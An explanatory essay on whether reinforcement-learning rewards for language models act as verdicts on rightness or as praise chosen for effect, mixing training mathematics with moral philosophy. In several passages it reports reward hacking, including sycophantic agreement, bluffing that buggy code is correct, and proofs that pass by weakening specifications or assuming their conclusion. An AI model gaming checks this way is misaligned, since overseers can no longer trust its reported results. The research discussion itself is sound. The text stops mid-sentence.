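# Is a training reward better understood as praise or as a verdict on rightness?

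## What a training reward does, and what the question asks

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a number for each one, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more common. Developers train language models this way after the models have learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, and then to follow instructions from example conversations. Reinforcement learning changes which of its many possible replies a model tends to give. The number attached to each reply is the *training reward*.

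A training reward can be read as a verdict or as praise. A mark of nine out of ten on a school essay is a verdict on how good the essay was. A teacher who says "well done" is responding to the pupil, and may choose those words partly for their effect on the pupil. Whether a training reward is more like the mark, the "well done", or neither depends partly on how the training works.

### The training loop

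Suppose a user with a cold tells a model that antibiotics will clear it up and asks the model to confirm this. The belief is false, since viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The model could agree warmly and wish the user a quick recovery. It could say bluntly that antibiotics do nothing for a cold. Or it could correct the user and explain in a friendly way how viruses differ from bacteria.

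In training, the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. The training software first samples one or more replies to this prompt according to those probabilities. A person, a program or another model then gives each reply a reward. Finally, the software adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings that fix its behaviour, so that replies that scored well become slightly more probable and replies that scored badly become slightly less probable. It then moves on to other prompts. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes runs that repeat this cycle over thousands or even millions of batches.

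### Where the number comes from

One source of rewards is human comparison, in which an annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert explains that developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Annotators cannot read every reply a model produces in training, so developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which outputs people (or an AI judge standing in for them) will prefer. The reward model then supplies the rewards.

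The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every reply has a score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With equal scores, the chance is one half. With a gap of one point it is about 73%, and with a gap of three points about 95%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. If three in four annotators prefer the warm agreement about antibiotics to the blunt correction, the best-fitting gap is about 1.1 points in favour of the false reply. Truth affects the scores only as far as it influences the annotators' choices, which is why this source of reward comes up so often in discussions of *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering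 a user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

Lambert points out that adding ten points to every score changes none of the formula's predictions, so a score of 4 from a reward model means nothing by itself. The formula is also an assumption about how people judge. In lecture slides, Lambert calls it a useful approximation, "not a law of nature".

Developers don't need a reward model when a program can check the answer. The program compares a final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns a 1 or a 0. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable where possible. A program returns the same score every time and takes very little compute, while a learned reward model is an approximation whose errors the policy can learn to exploit. Even a programmed reward often measures more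 than correctness, though. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the common practice of adding one term for a correct answer to another for the required format.

Much of what people want from a model falls between these cases. No program can check whether a reply about a cold is accurate, complete and kind, yet a simple "which do you prefer?" throws away most of what an expert could say about it. Rubrics are a compromise. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each of roughly 20,000 medical prompts, and did the same for science. Each criterion had a weight. Another model then judged the replies, and in one version of the method the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a reply met:

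r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

An automatic check is the special case with a single criterion. Here is an invented rubric for the question about the cold, using the four weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential, important and optional criteria and to pitfalls:

| Criterion | Weight | Agrees warmly | Corrects bluntly | Corrects with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
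| Says that antibiotics do not work on colds | 1.0 | no | yes | yes |
| Explains why | 0.7 | no | no | yes |
| Has a friendly tone | 0.3 | yes | no | yes |
| Avoids misinformation | 0.9 | no | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.10** | **0.66** | **1.00** |

In the version that did best in the experiments, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10 instead of a sum. The resulting models scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on a benchmark of clinical conversations than models whose judge had no rubric.

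Developers also combine sources of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports work in which automatic checks for closed problems plus rubrics for open-ended ones did better than either alone. Any combination produces a single number that stands in for what the trainer wants. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this number a proxy objective. The gap between the proxy and the trainer's aim allows *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the trainer did not intend.

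### From the number to a changed model

The simplest rule for turning rewards into changes is the policy-gradient update known as REINFORCE. Written for a single reply y to a prompt x, it is:

change in θ = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives reply y to prompt x. The last factor, the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, is the direction to move the weights to make this reply more likely. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The reward is r, and the *baseline*, b, is the reward the current policy is expected to get on this prompt. The difference r − b is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the reply did than expected. The weights move along the gradient in proportion to the advantage, so a positive advantage makes the reply more likely, a negative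 one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves the weights unchanged.

Rewards vary widely between sampled replies, which makes the updates noisy, so trainers subtract a baseline, b, to reduce the noise. Subtracting b doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible replies sum to one, so a uniform push on every reply cancels out. The best baseline for this purpose, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), is the expected reward for the prompt. Nobody knows this value exactly, so trainers commonly estimate it for each reply by averaging the rewards of other replies sampled for the same prompt.

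The rewards from the table illustrate the effect of the baseline, which is the expected reward. Suppose that early in training the model agrees warmly 50% of the time, corrects bluntly 30% of the time and corrects with reasons 20% of the time. The expected reward is then 0.45. Warm agreement has an advantage of −0.35, blunt correction +0.21 and reasoned correction +0.55, so training makes both kinds of correction more likely. Later the model corrects with reasons 80% of the time, corrects bluntly 15% of the time and agrees warmly 5% of the time. The expected reward is now 0.90, which gives blunt correction an advantage of −0.24. The same reward of 0.66 therefore makes blunt correction more likely early in training and less likely later.

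Many real systems also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts too far from a frozen copy of the model from before training, though Lambert notes that this penalty has become less common since developers turned to checkable rewards. Several popular methods apply the same advantage to every word of a reply. If a reply contains a sound explanation and a careless last line, training makes both more likely or both less likely.

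### Four things that "good" can mean

To call a reply good, and to reward it for being good, can mean several things that moral philosophers keep apart.

A *good outcome* is a state of affairs worth having, however it came about. If a doctor opens the wrong file, prescribes a drug meant for somebody else and happens to cure the patient, the outcome is still good.

A *right act* is the thing to do in the circumstances. If a doctor prescribes what all the evidence favours and the patient has a reaction nobody could have foreseen, most people would say the doctor acted rightly and had bad luck. Philosophers disagree about this. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Results the Test of Right and Wrong* of his *Ethics* (1912), held that rightness depends on actual consequences. He saw that this view makes a careful choice wrong if it turns out not to be the best, and he granted that this may seem outrageous.

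Whether someone is a *praiseworthy agent*, one who deserves praise, depends on their motives and situation as well as on whether the act was right. In *Moral Worth* (2002), Arpaly imagines two people who give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely because an accountant urged it. The donations are equally desirable, but the donors do not deserve the same praise. Arpaly holds that an agent is praiseworthy for a right act when they did it for the reasons that make it right, even if they don't know that those are the right reasons.

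*Praising* an action is a further act, by somebody else. Telech, in *Praise* (2022), describes Alicia, who gives up hours of her week to help an asylum seeker with his application, and her colleague Cleo, who tells her that this was very kind. Philosophers dispute whether the praise lies in Cleo's judgement of Alicia, in her warm feeling towards Alicia, or in what she says, but all of them can agree that it is distinct from Alicia's help. Moore inferred from this separation that to say someone deserves praise is to say that praising them would be right, which leaves open whether the original act was right. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, argued that one can be right without the other, using Henry Sidgwick's distinction between the usefulness of an action and the usefulness of praising it.

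All four have a counterpart in the case of the cold. The outcome is good if the user does not take a useless course of antibiotics. The right act is presumably to tell the user the truth in a way they can use. Praiseworthiness would depend on whether the reply came from something like concern to inform the user or only from a habit of producing text in a form that had scored well, though it is unclear whether the notion applies to a model at all. The closest candidate for praising is the trainer's act of assigning 1.00, and the trainer could assign that same number because of the outcome, the rightness of the act or its praiseworthiness.

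### Three questions in one

The question of whether a reward is praise or a verdict contains three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

One question is what number the trainer should assign. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes "what you reward and how much" as a central difficulty of the method, and adds that being able to check an answer does not remove it. A trainer who can verify every answer still has to decide whether style, consistency or length should count, and by how much.

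Another question is what, if anything, the learner can find out from the number. A pupil who sees nine out of ten on an essay learns what the teacher thought of it. In the loop described above, the model never reads its reward as it would read a sentence, because the reward is only a multiplier in the update. It is debatable whether a multiplier can still be a message.

Another question is how the reward changes the model, which experiments can help answer. A trainer might give the warm agreement a low reward, intending to judge the reply false, but that intention does not determine what the model learns. The model might become more truthful, or it might equally become curt with anyone who mentions antibiotics or learn to avoid medical questions altogether.

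There are three competing answers to these questions. On the *verdict view*, a reward is, or should be, a judgment of how right or good the output was. The warm agreement about antibiotics should get a low reward because it is false and unhelpful, and the reasoned correction should get a high one because it is accurate and useful.

On the *praise view*, a reward is a response to the learner, and the trainer should choose it for its effects on what the learner becomes. A trainer might reward a model's clumsy but honest correction more than its quality alone warrants, if that would help make the model honest.

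On the *selection view*, a reward only makes the processes behind an output more or less likely, and carries no message. A low reward for the warm agreement matters because of the processes it weakens. It isn't a criticism of the reply, and it doesn't discourage anyone.

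## The view that a reward is a verdict on rightness

The verdict view comes from an older idea about goals, called the *reward hypothesis*. As Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that whatever we mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time.

Sutton and Andrew Barto explain the hypothesis in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook. A robot in a maze gets −1 for every step before it escapes, so the fastest escape earns the highest total. A chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. They write that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished". They would not reward the chess program for capturing pieces, because a program rewarded for captures might learn to make them even when that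 loses the game.

The hypothesis so far fits a burglar's goals as well as a doctor's, so it doesn't yet involve right and wrong. The verdict view adds that a trainer wants a model's outputs to be right or good. If so, a reward that truly indicates what the trainer wants must indicate how right or good each output was.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that intelligence, with all its abilities, can arise from maximizing a reward in a rich enough environment. They distinguished this larger claim from Sutton's. A kitchen robot that maximizes cleanliness, for example, would need to see which utensils are dirty, remember where they go and persuade small children to make less mess. They describe a reward as a measurement of progress towards a goal, which is close to the language of verdicts. But they also suspect that many different rewards would produce much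 the same abilities. A squirrel that minimizes pain needs perception and memory, and so does one that minimizes hunger. If they are right, a model's capability is no evidence that its reward was well chosen, so the trainer has more reason to care what the reward measures.

For language models, the verdict view is usually the claim that reward models estimate human values. The Bradley-Terry formula suggests this reading, since Lambert describes people's choices under it as noisy reflections of each reply's hidden strength. Annotators are then like imperfect thermometers, and the reward model combines their readings. Some reward models come closer still to giving verdicts. Developers train an *outcome reward model* on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, and it outputs the probability that a solution ends in the right answer. A *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning. With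 ordinary preference data, there is a further gap between reward and rightness, because people may prefer replies for bad reasons.

### The case for accurate rewards

The strongest argument for the view concerns where training ends up. For a prompt x, the expected reward of a policy is

J = Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible replies y. This is a weighted average of the rewards, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The policy that maximizes it therefore gives all its probability to whichever reply has the highest reward.

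Suppose a trainer wants to encourage honesty and gives a clumsy but honest correction about antibiotics a reward of 1.10, while a clear and friendly correction gets 1.00. Early in training, when the model mostly agrees with the user, the bonus may well help. But if training runs to its end with those rewards, the model will always give the clumsy correction. Stronger optimization therefore makes it more important that the reward match the merits of the reply.

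This argument shows less than it may seem to. It requires only that the best reply have the highest reward, not that the other rewards be accurate. It also assumes that the rewards stay fixed, but a trainer could withdraw the bonus once honest replies became common. Finally, it assumes that training gets near the maximum reward, but the researcher Alex Turner disputes that maximizing reward is a good description of what trained models do.

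A reward that passes this test always exists in principle. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if the goal is a fixed rule naming one action for each situation, a trainer can give +1 for that action and −1 for anything else. But to write such a reward, the trainer must already know the right action in every situation. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that an agent whose rewards come from experts' opinions of its actions can't discover strategies that the experts undervalue. They propose *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences. A health assistant's reward might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a cake's score would come from the person who eats it rather than an expert who reads the recipe. Such a reward can still be accurate, but about the outcome rather than the act.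 Moore would have seen little difference between the two, but the difference is large for anyone who thinks a careful doctor can act rightly and have bad luck.

Another argument, which seems right, is that errors in a score meant to be accurate can be found before training. Suppose a tired annotator gives the warm agreement about antibiotics a 0.9. On the verdict view that score is false, and anybody who knows a little medicine can find the error by reading the reply. If the score is only a means of influencing the model, it can't be false, though it can work badly. People can correct a badly chosen incentive too, but the trainer may not discover the mistake until the model has changed. Silver and Sutton's proposal includes a way to make corrections. A neural network would choose which measurements count towards a user's goal, and the user's reported satisfaction would show when it had chosen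 badly.

Outsiders can make the same check. With a sample of replies and their scores, a regulator or a rival laboratory could test whether false replies scored low, even if they knew nothing about the model's state or the trainer's plans for it. They would need to know both to assess a reward chosen for its effects. *What Broke & Why* makes a related point about programmed rewards: engineers can reason about what such a reward pushes the model towards because it is a known computation, and they need to be able to do this before they can diagnose anything that goes wrong. Outside audits work less well on rubrics. An outsider can check whether a reply explains why antibiotics don't work on colds, but has no obvious way to check whether that explanation should have a weight of 0.7.

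### Verdicts in mathematics and code

The practical argument is that rewards for correctness have worked. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people. It then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning against a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

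Trainers usually reward code for passing tests, but a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, instead used a program verifier, which is software that tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. One specification, for example, requires a search routine to return the first position of a number in a list, or the length of the list if the number isn't there. The model had to write both the program and the annotations that the verifier needs for its proof.

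Ma and colleagues tested the models on problems kept out of training. On DafnyBench, the share of programs that passed verification was 66.1% before training and 93.5% after it. On SWE-Proof, a benchmark that they built from real changes to software projects, the share was 56.3% before training, and afterwards every program passed. The trained models also improved on three other sets of problems, one of which used a programming language and a verifier that were not used in training.

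This is strong evidence that accurate rewards can teach a skill. It is weaker evidence for bare verdicts. When Ma and colleagues rewarded only a pass, under otherwise identical settings, the DafnyBench figure reached 71.0%. Early in training almost every attempt fails, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. Ma and colleagues therefore gave credit for the weighted share of the proof that an attempt completed. They also had to deal with attempts that pass dishonestly, by weakening the specification or by inserting a command that makes the verifier assume what it should prove. An additional check looks for both tricks, and the resulting scores fall into bands:

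| What the model submits | Score before minor penalties |
|---|---|
| A complete proof with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| An honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| A proof that passes only because the specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

A verdict holder can accept nearly all of this. A graded verdict is still a verdict, and an examiner also gives marks for a half-finished proof. The partial credit does go against Sutton and Barto's advice about chess pieces, but Ma and colleagues limit the danger. They fix the list of things to be proved in advance, so a model can't raise its score by setting itself easier ones, and any complete proof outscores any partial one. (There is also a special form of extra reward, known as potential-based shaping, that provably leaves the best policy unchanged.)

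The −1.5 penalty for submitting nothing is harder to read as a verdict, because submitting nothing is not obviously worse than submitting a worthless proof. Ma and colleagues chose the number for its effect on the model. They explain that without the penalty, a model whose attempts mostly score near zero might learn never to submit.

Correctness is also only part of what developers want. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, that reasoned well after reinforcement learning but whose output was hard to read and mixed languages. Its developers then trained for consistent language, and later added a second stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

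Even where a program can check answers, it may check only some of them. In one task from *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model looks at a piece of code and answers either that it is correct, with no justification, or that it has a bug, with an example that triggers it. Answering "correct" always earns a fixed reward, a valid example earns a larger one, and anything else earns nothing. Suppose the two rewards are 0.3 and 1, and the code has a bug. A model that can find a valid example 20% of the time earns 0.2 on average by looking for one and 0.3 by bluffing that the code is correct. A model that succeeds 50% of the time averages 0.5 by looking, so it earns more by being honest. The same reward could therefore teach a weak model to bluff and a strong one to be honest.

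Someone who holds the verdict view can fairly answer that nobody checked the claim that the code was correct, so the 0.3 was never a verdict on it. A verifier like the one Ma and colleagues used could check such claims, at least for code with a formal specification, but nothing comparable exists for most of what people ask language models.

### Reward as evidence

A more modest version of the view treats the reward as fallible evidence about an output's value rather than as the value itself. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) develops this version for human and animal minds. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward both teaches the agent and is what the agent tries to maximize. De Font-Reaulx thinks that reward teaches us but isn't what we try to maximize. The taste of sugar, for example, teaches us to want certain foods, but the taste isn't what we are after. He compares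 this to sight, where light on the retina changes our estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the light.

Formally, a hidden parameter φ fixes the *basic value* of each step the agent takes, which is the thing the agent is really trying to obtain. The agent never sees φ. It receives reward signals whose probability depends on φ, and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

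P(φ | history and new signal) ∝ P(new signal | φ, the latest step) × P(φ | history)

On this account an agent has no reason to tamper with its own reward, because pressing a button that produces the signal directly would only create misleading evidence, much as staring at an optical illusion does. The agent can also revise its estimate without any new reward. In De Font-Reaulx's example, a person wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less.

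A language model in ordinary training does not keep a belief about φ that it updates in this way. But De Font-Reaulx shows that an agent doesn't need such a belief. In simple settings, a standard learning rule still arrives at the true values if the signal is right on average. Similarly, if random errors in the reward average out to zero for each reply, the average REINFORCE update is the same as it would be with perfect rewards.

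If annotators' scores for the warm agreement about antibiotics scatter evenly around the rubric's 0.10, training becomes slower and noisier but still moves in the same direction on average. If annotators enjoy agreement and add 0.60 to it every time, warm agreement gets 0.70, which beats the blunt correction's 0.66. Collecting more scores won't help. De Font-Reaulx describes the same kind of failure in eating, where the agent never learns the right values if the true aim is a healthy diet and the signal is sugar.

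This version fits the experimental record better than the strict one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* studies rewards from AI judges, and its main finding is that training tolerates erroneous rewards. A separate judge, labelled "golden", evaluated the trained models, and the paper cautions that agreement with this judge doesn't establish correctness. If both judges overrated confident prose, the comparison would not reveal it.

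The evidence reading also gives a trainer a reason to stop before the score reaches its maximum, and to look for other evidence when the score climbs unusually high. The update rule, however, works the same way whether the reward was good evidence or bad. So the evidence reading is a much better account of how a trainer should regard rewards than of anything in the model.

### How far a proxy can be trusted

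If rewards are imperfect estimates, a trainer needs to know which imperfections are safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave a strict answer in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare a true reward, which captures what the trainer wants, with the proxy the trainer uses. The proxy is *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward, so it is hackable if even one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

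Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy leaves out the kitchen, but it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward. Now suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. A robot that switched from the second plan to the first would raise its proxy reward and leave the house dirtier.

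Ignoring fine differences can be just as risky. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for the attic and bedroom together than for the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. A policy that cleans only the attic, half the time, has a higher expected proxy reward than one that cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen always (0.5 against 0.4), but a much lower true reward (0.5 against 1.4). Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that can choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the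 same for every policy. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem. A language model samples its replies, so it is a policy that chooses at random.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that learned reward functions are perhaps best seen as "auxiliaries to policy learning", or aids for producing a good policy, rather than as specifications for a system to optimize. They add that their strict definitions weaken this conclusion, because a proxy counts as hackable if any bad switch between policies exists, even one that training would never make. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

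Someone who thinks a reward is a verdict on rightness can accept the theorem. It shows that verdicts are hard to write, because even an almost accurate one may be unsafe to optimize without limit, but it doesn't show that a reward is something other than a verdict. In fact, the definition of hackability depends on a true reward, and calling a proxy hackable means that it is inaccurate by that standard. If rewards had no standard of accuracy, a proxy couldn't misrepresent anything.

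That reply defends the verdict view as an ideal but makes it somewhat less useful in practice. A trainer who can't write an exact verdict still has to choose a number, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the most accurate number available will produce the best model. The trainer then has to consider what each candidate reward would do in training, which a trainer following the praise view would do from the start.

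### Several values in one number

Another objection would apply even to a trainer with perfect judgment. A reply can be true, kind and safe to different degrees, and the reward merges these into the single number that the update uses. Under the rubric for the cold, the blunt correction scored 0.66 because it lacked warmth and an explanation. A friendly reply that contained no misinformation and explained how viruses differ from bacteria, but omitted the main point that antibiotics don't work on colds, would also score 0.66.

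Silver and colleagues had anticipated the worry and answered that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objected that fixed weights can't reach every reasonable compromise. For example, one reply might score 1 for truth and 0 for kindness, another 0 for truth and 1 for kindness, and a third 0.45 on both. Many people would choose the third. No pair of weights adding up to 1 will select it, because it always totals 0.45 and one of the other two always totals at least 0.5. A different formula, such as taking the lower of the two scores, would select it. So the example counts against adding up weighted scores, which many rubrics do, more than against using a single number.

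Vamplew and colleagues also point to strict priorities, where even the smallest gain in truth outweighs any amount of kindness. A single number can't represent that ordering if both vary continuously, but it can if they come in a few coarse levels. Ma and colleagues used score bands that put honesty about the proof above progress on it, which works because progress can never add more than one point.

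In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove that, on their reading of the hypothesis, a reward can express a set of preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The preferences must rank any two prospects, and they must not be circular. Mixing two prospects with the same third one must not reverse their order. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Finally, putting the same event before two possible futures must scale the difference between them by a fixed factor.

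A rule such as "be as helpful as possible, but keep expected harm within a limit" can break these conditions. Suppose safety must average at least 0. Policy A has helpfulness 5 and safety 0, and policy B has helpfulness 10 and safety −1. Only A is allowed, so A is better. Mixing each policy half and half with a very cautious one that has helpfulness 0 and safety 1 gives helpfulness 2.5 and safety 0.5 for A's mixture, and helpfulness 5 and safety 0 for B's. Both mixtures are allowed, and B's is better because it is more helpful. The order has reversed, so no single reward expresses the rule.

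Bowling and colleagues don't count cases like this as goals in their sense, and they observe that using several separate rewards always means giving up at least one of the conditions. It is debatable whether that is a defect in the rule or in the conditions. The condition about gambles implies that some small risk of disaster is worth taking for a modest benefit. That sounds monstrous as a principle, but most people accept a small risk of a fatal crash when they drive to the pharmacy.

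The requirement to rank any two prospects is harder to defend for moral verdicts. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared at all. Having no ranking is different from finding two things equally good. If a trainer thinks a frank reply and a merciful one are incomparable, no pair of rewards can express that view, because giving them different rewards ranks them and giving them the same reward treats them as equally good.

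## The view that a reward is praise, chosen for its effects

A trainer who can't express a judgment in a single number still has to assign one, and could choose it based on how it will affect the model. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce, applied the same test to praise long before anyone trained a model.

Sidgwick discussed praise in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, because of a difficulty in his own theory. If it is always wrong to do anything except what you believe will produce the most happiness, nobody can do more than their duty, and there seems to be nothing left to admire. He kept admiration anyway because it is useful. People naturally compare each other with an average rather than an ideal, and admiring those who rise above the average encourages more of the same conduct. He also thought people need both praise and blame to do their duty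 as well as they can. He held that it is reasonable to praise any conduct that tends to produce more happiness than an average person's would in the same circumstances. The average depends on the era and the country, and he wanted people to keep trying to raise it.

This rule lets a utilitarian praise acts that are strictly wrong. If the best thing a rich man could do is give half his income to famine relief, he acts wrongly by the strict standard when he gives only a tenth. But if his neighbours give nothing, praising him will probably bring in more gifts than scolding him would. Sidgwick applied the same test to character. A utilitarian will praise a motive if the world would be happier with more of it, and can admire it even while disapproving of a particular act it led to.

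In his half of *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Smart describes a man who jumps into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938, saves someone from drowning and finds that he has rescued Hitler. Smart calls an act right if it actually has the best results of any available act, so he counts the rescue as wrong. But the man acted from a desire to save life, which usually leads people to act rightly. Smart would praise him, and perhaps give him a medal, so that others would copy him.

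Praise and rightness differ even more in other cases in the book. In a just war, a sailor captures the commander of an enemy submarine. Everything the commander did with his skill was harmful, yet the sailor does well to honour him, because the sailor's own men will then want to be as brave and capable. Smart would also hardly blame the blacksmith in the nursery rhyme, whose carelessness was very wrong by its results, since a missing horseshoe nail led to the loss of a kingdom. The blacksmith had no reason to think that a kingdom depended on one nail, and heavy blame might make him so anxious that he shod more horses badly. Nor would Smart praise every useful quality. Self-love is useful in moderation, but most people already have too much of it, so he would praise altruism and not self-love.

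The philosopher Derek Parfit called a related kind of case *blameless wrongdoing*. Clare can either give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one, and she chooses her child out of love. She judges acts by their outcomes, so she believes she has acted wrongly. But the world is better on the whole because parents love their children, and parents can't suspend that love whenever a stranger's need is greater. Parfit argued that if it would be wrong for Clare to rid herself of this love, she doesn't deserve blame for acting on it. Blame is useful when it would improve someone's motives, and Clare's are already among the best she could have.

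### The argument and its premises

Applied to training, the argument has three premises:

1. Assigning a reward is an act of the trainer's, separate from the output that receives it.
2. A trainer should judge acts of this kind by their effects on the learner.
3. The reward with the best effects on the learner may differ from the one that matches how right or good the output was.

If all three are true, a trainer should sometimes assign a reward that doesn't match the merits of the output.

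Assigning a reward is plainly an act when a person reads a reply and types in a score. In most training, however, a program or a reward model scores the replies. The trainer's act is to choose the scoring rule, which then applies to a vast number of replies, so the trainer is more like a lawmaker than a teacher. A teacher can praise a weak answer because a timid pupil has spoken up for the first time, and people who train an agent by hand may likewise adjust their feedback to its progress. A reward model's input is usually only the prompt and the reply. Smart called it irrational "rule worship" to keep to a generally useful rule when breaking it would plainly do more good, but a scoring program can't make an exception that nobody wrote into it. The premise that assigning a reward is an act is therefore true, but the trainer has less freedom than Sidgwick's praisers had.

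The claim that effects on the learner should settle the matter is more doubtful. A teacher who raises the mark on a weak essay may keep a pupil from giving up, but universities and employers also read marks, and other pupils compare theirs. Even a utilitarian, who counts effects on everybody, could object to the higher mark. Training rewards usually have fewer readers. The software uses the number once, and a person may never look at it. When people do rely on the scores, their interests count too. An auditor might use them to check for false replies, and an engineer might reuse the reward model to pick the best of several replies for a customer. Both would want accurate scores, even if different scores had been better for the model in training.

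A non-utilitarian could object that people should give praise only when the recipient deserves it. The strength of this objection depends on whether a model can deserve praise at all. If it can't, a high or low reward does it no injustice, and it becomes easier to accept that people should choose praise for its effects.

The claim that useful and accurate rewards can differ depends on how a model learns. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so adjusting them after one reply also changes how it answers other prompts. Its dispositions may therefore be as coarse as Clare's love for her child. If it instead learned its reply to each prompt separately, a reward for one reply would not affect the others. There would then be no reason to reward a bad reply for the sake of the disposition behind it, just as there would be no reason to give the rescuer a medal if it could influence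 only future rescues of Hitler.

Suppose a model looks up a drug dose in a respected medical guideline, but the dose is a misprint, so the model passes on the wrong one. A low reward would be a fair verdict on the reply, but it might make the model less inclined to consult guidelines. If the trainer follows Smart and gives a high reward, the model becomes more likely to consult guidelines but also more likely to repeat the wrong dose, because the update raises the probability of the whole reply. A medal comes with an explanation that the rescuer was brave, and everyone understands that it isn't for saving Hitler, but the update comes with no such explanation. The trainer might do better to leave the example out of training, or to reward the lookup and the stated dose separately.

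A trainer also seldom knows in advance how far the effects of a reward will spread, whereas Smart could rely on a general understanding of how people respond to medals. Sidgwick admitted that utilitarian calculations are so complex and uncertain that they may turn out badly in most people's hands. A trainer who cares only about effects but can't predict them has a good reason to use accurate rewards as a rule of thumb. The argument justifies departing from accuracy only where there is evidence that this will help. Ma and colleagues' penalty for submitting no proof at all is a modest departure of this kind.

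### Praise for doing better than average

Sidgwick's average person has a close counterpart in the arithmetic of training. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used method and the one behind DeepSeek-R1. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and calculates the advantage of each reply i from its reward and those of the others:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

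The standard deviation measures how spread out a group's rewards are. It is about 0.12 in each of two groups of four answers to the same question, the first from early in training and the second from later.

| Stage | Rewards | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.82, −0.82, 0, +1.63 |
| Later | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.63, 0, +0.82, +0.82 |

All four early answers are poor, but the update makes the one that scored 0.4 more likely. It makes the later answer that scored 0.6 less likely, even though that answer is acceptable. This looks much like Sidgwick's rule, including the standard that rises as the learner improves. It also matches Smart's advice about self-love, because if every reply in the group is equally polite, politeness adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out, so the model gets no further encouragement to be polite.

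The likeness is imperfect. Sidgwick compared a person with other people of the same time and place, while GRPO compares a model's responses with one another. He also thought that in some parts of life people should praise what is admirable without condemning the rest. GRPO can't do that, because the advantages in a group add up to zero.

Someone who holds the verdict view has a good reply to all this. The trainer gave the early answer 0.4 and the later one 0.6, and those scores still rank the later answer higher. The comparison with the average comes afterwards, and it doesn't change what training aims at. For subtraction, this is correct, because the baseline b cancels out on average as long as it doesn't depend on which reply the model happens to sample. Since π × ∇ log π is equal to ∇π, its average contribution to the update is

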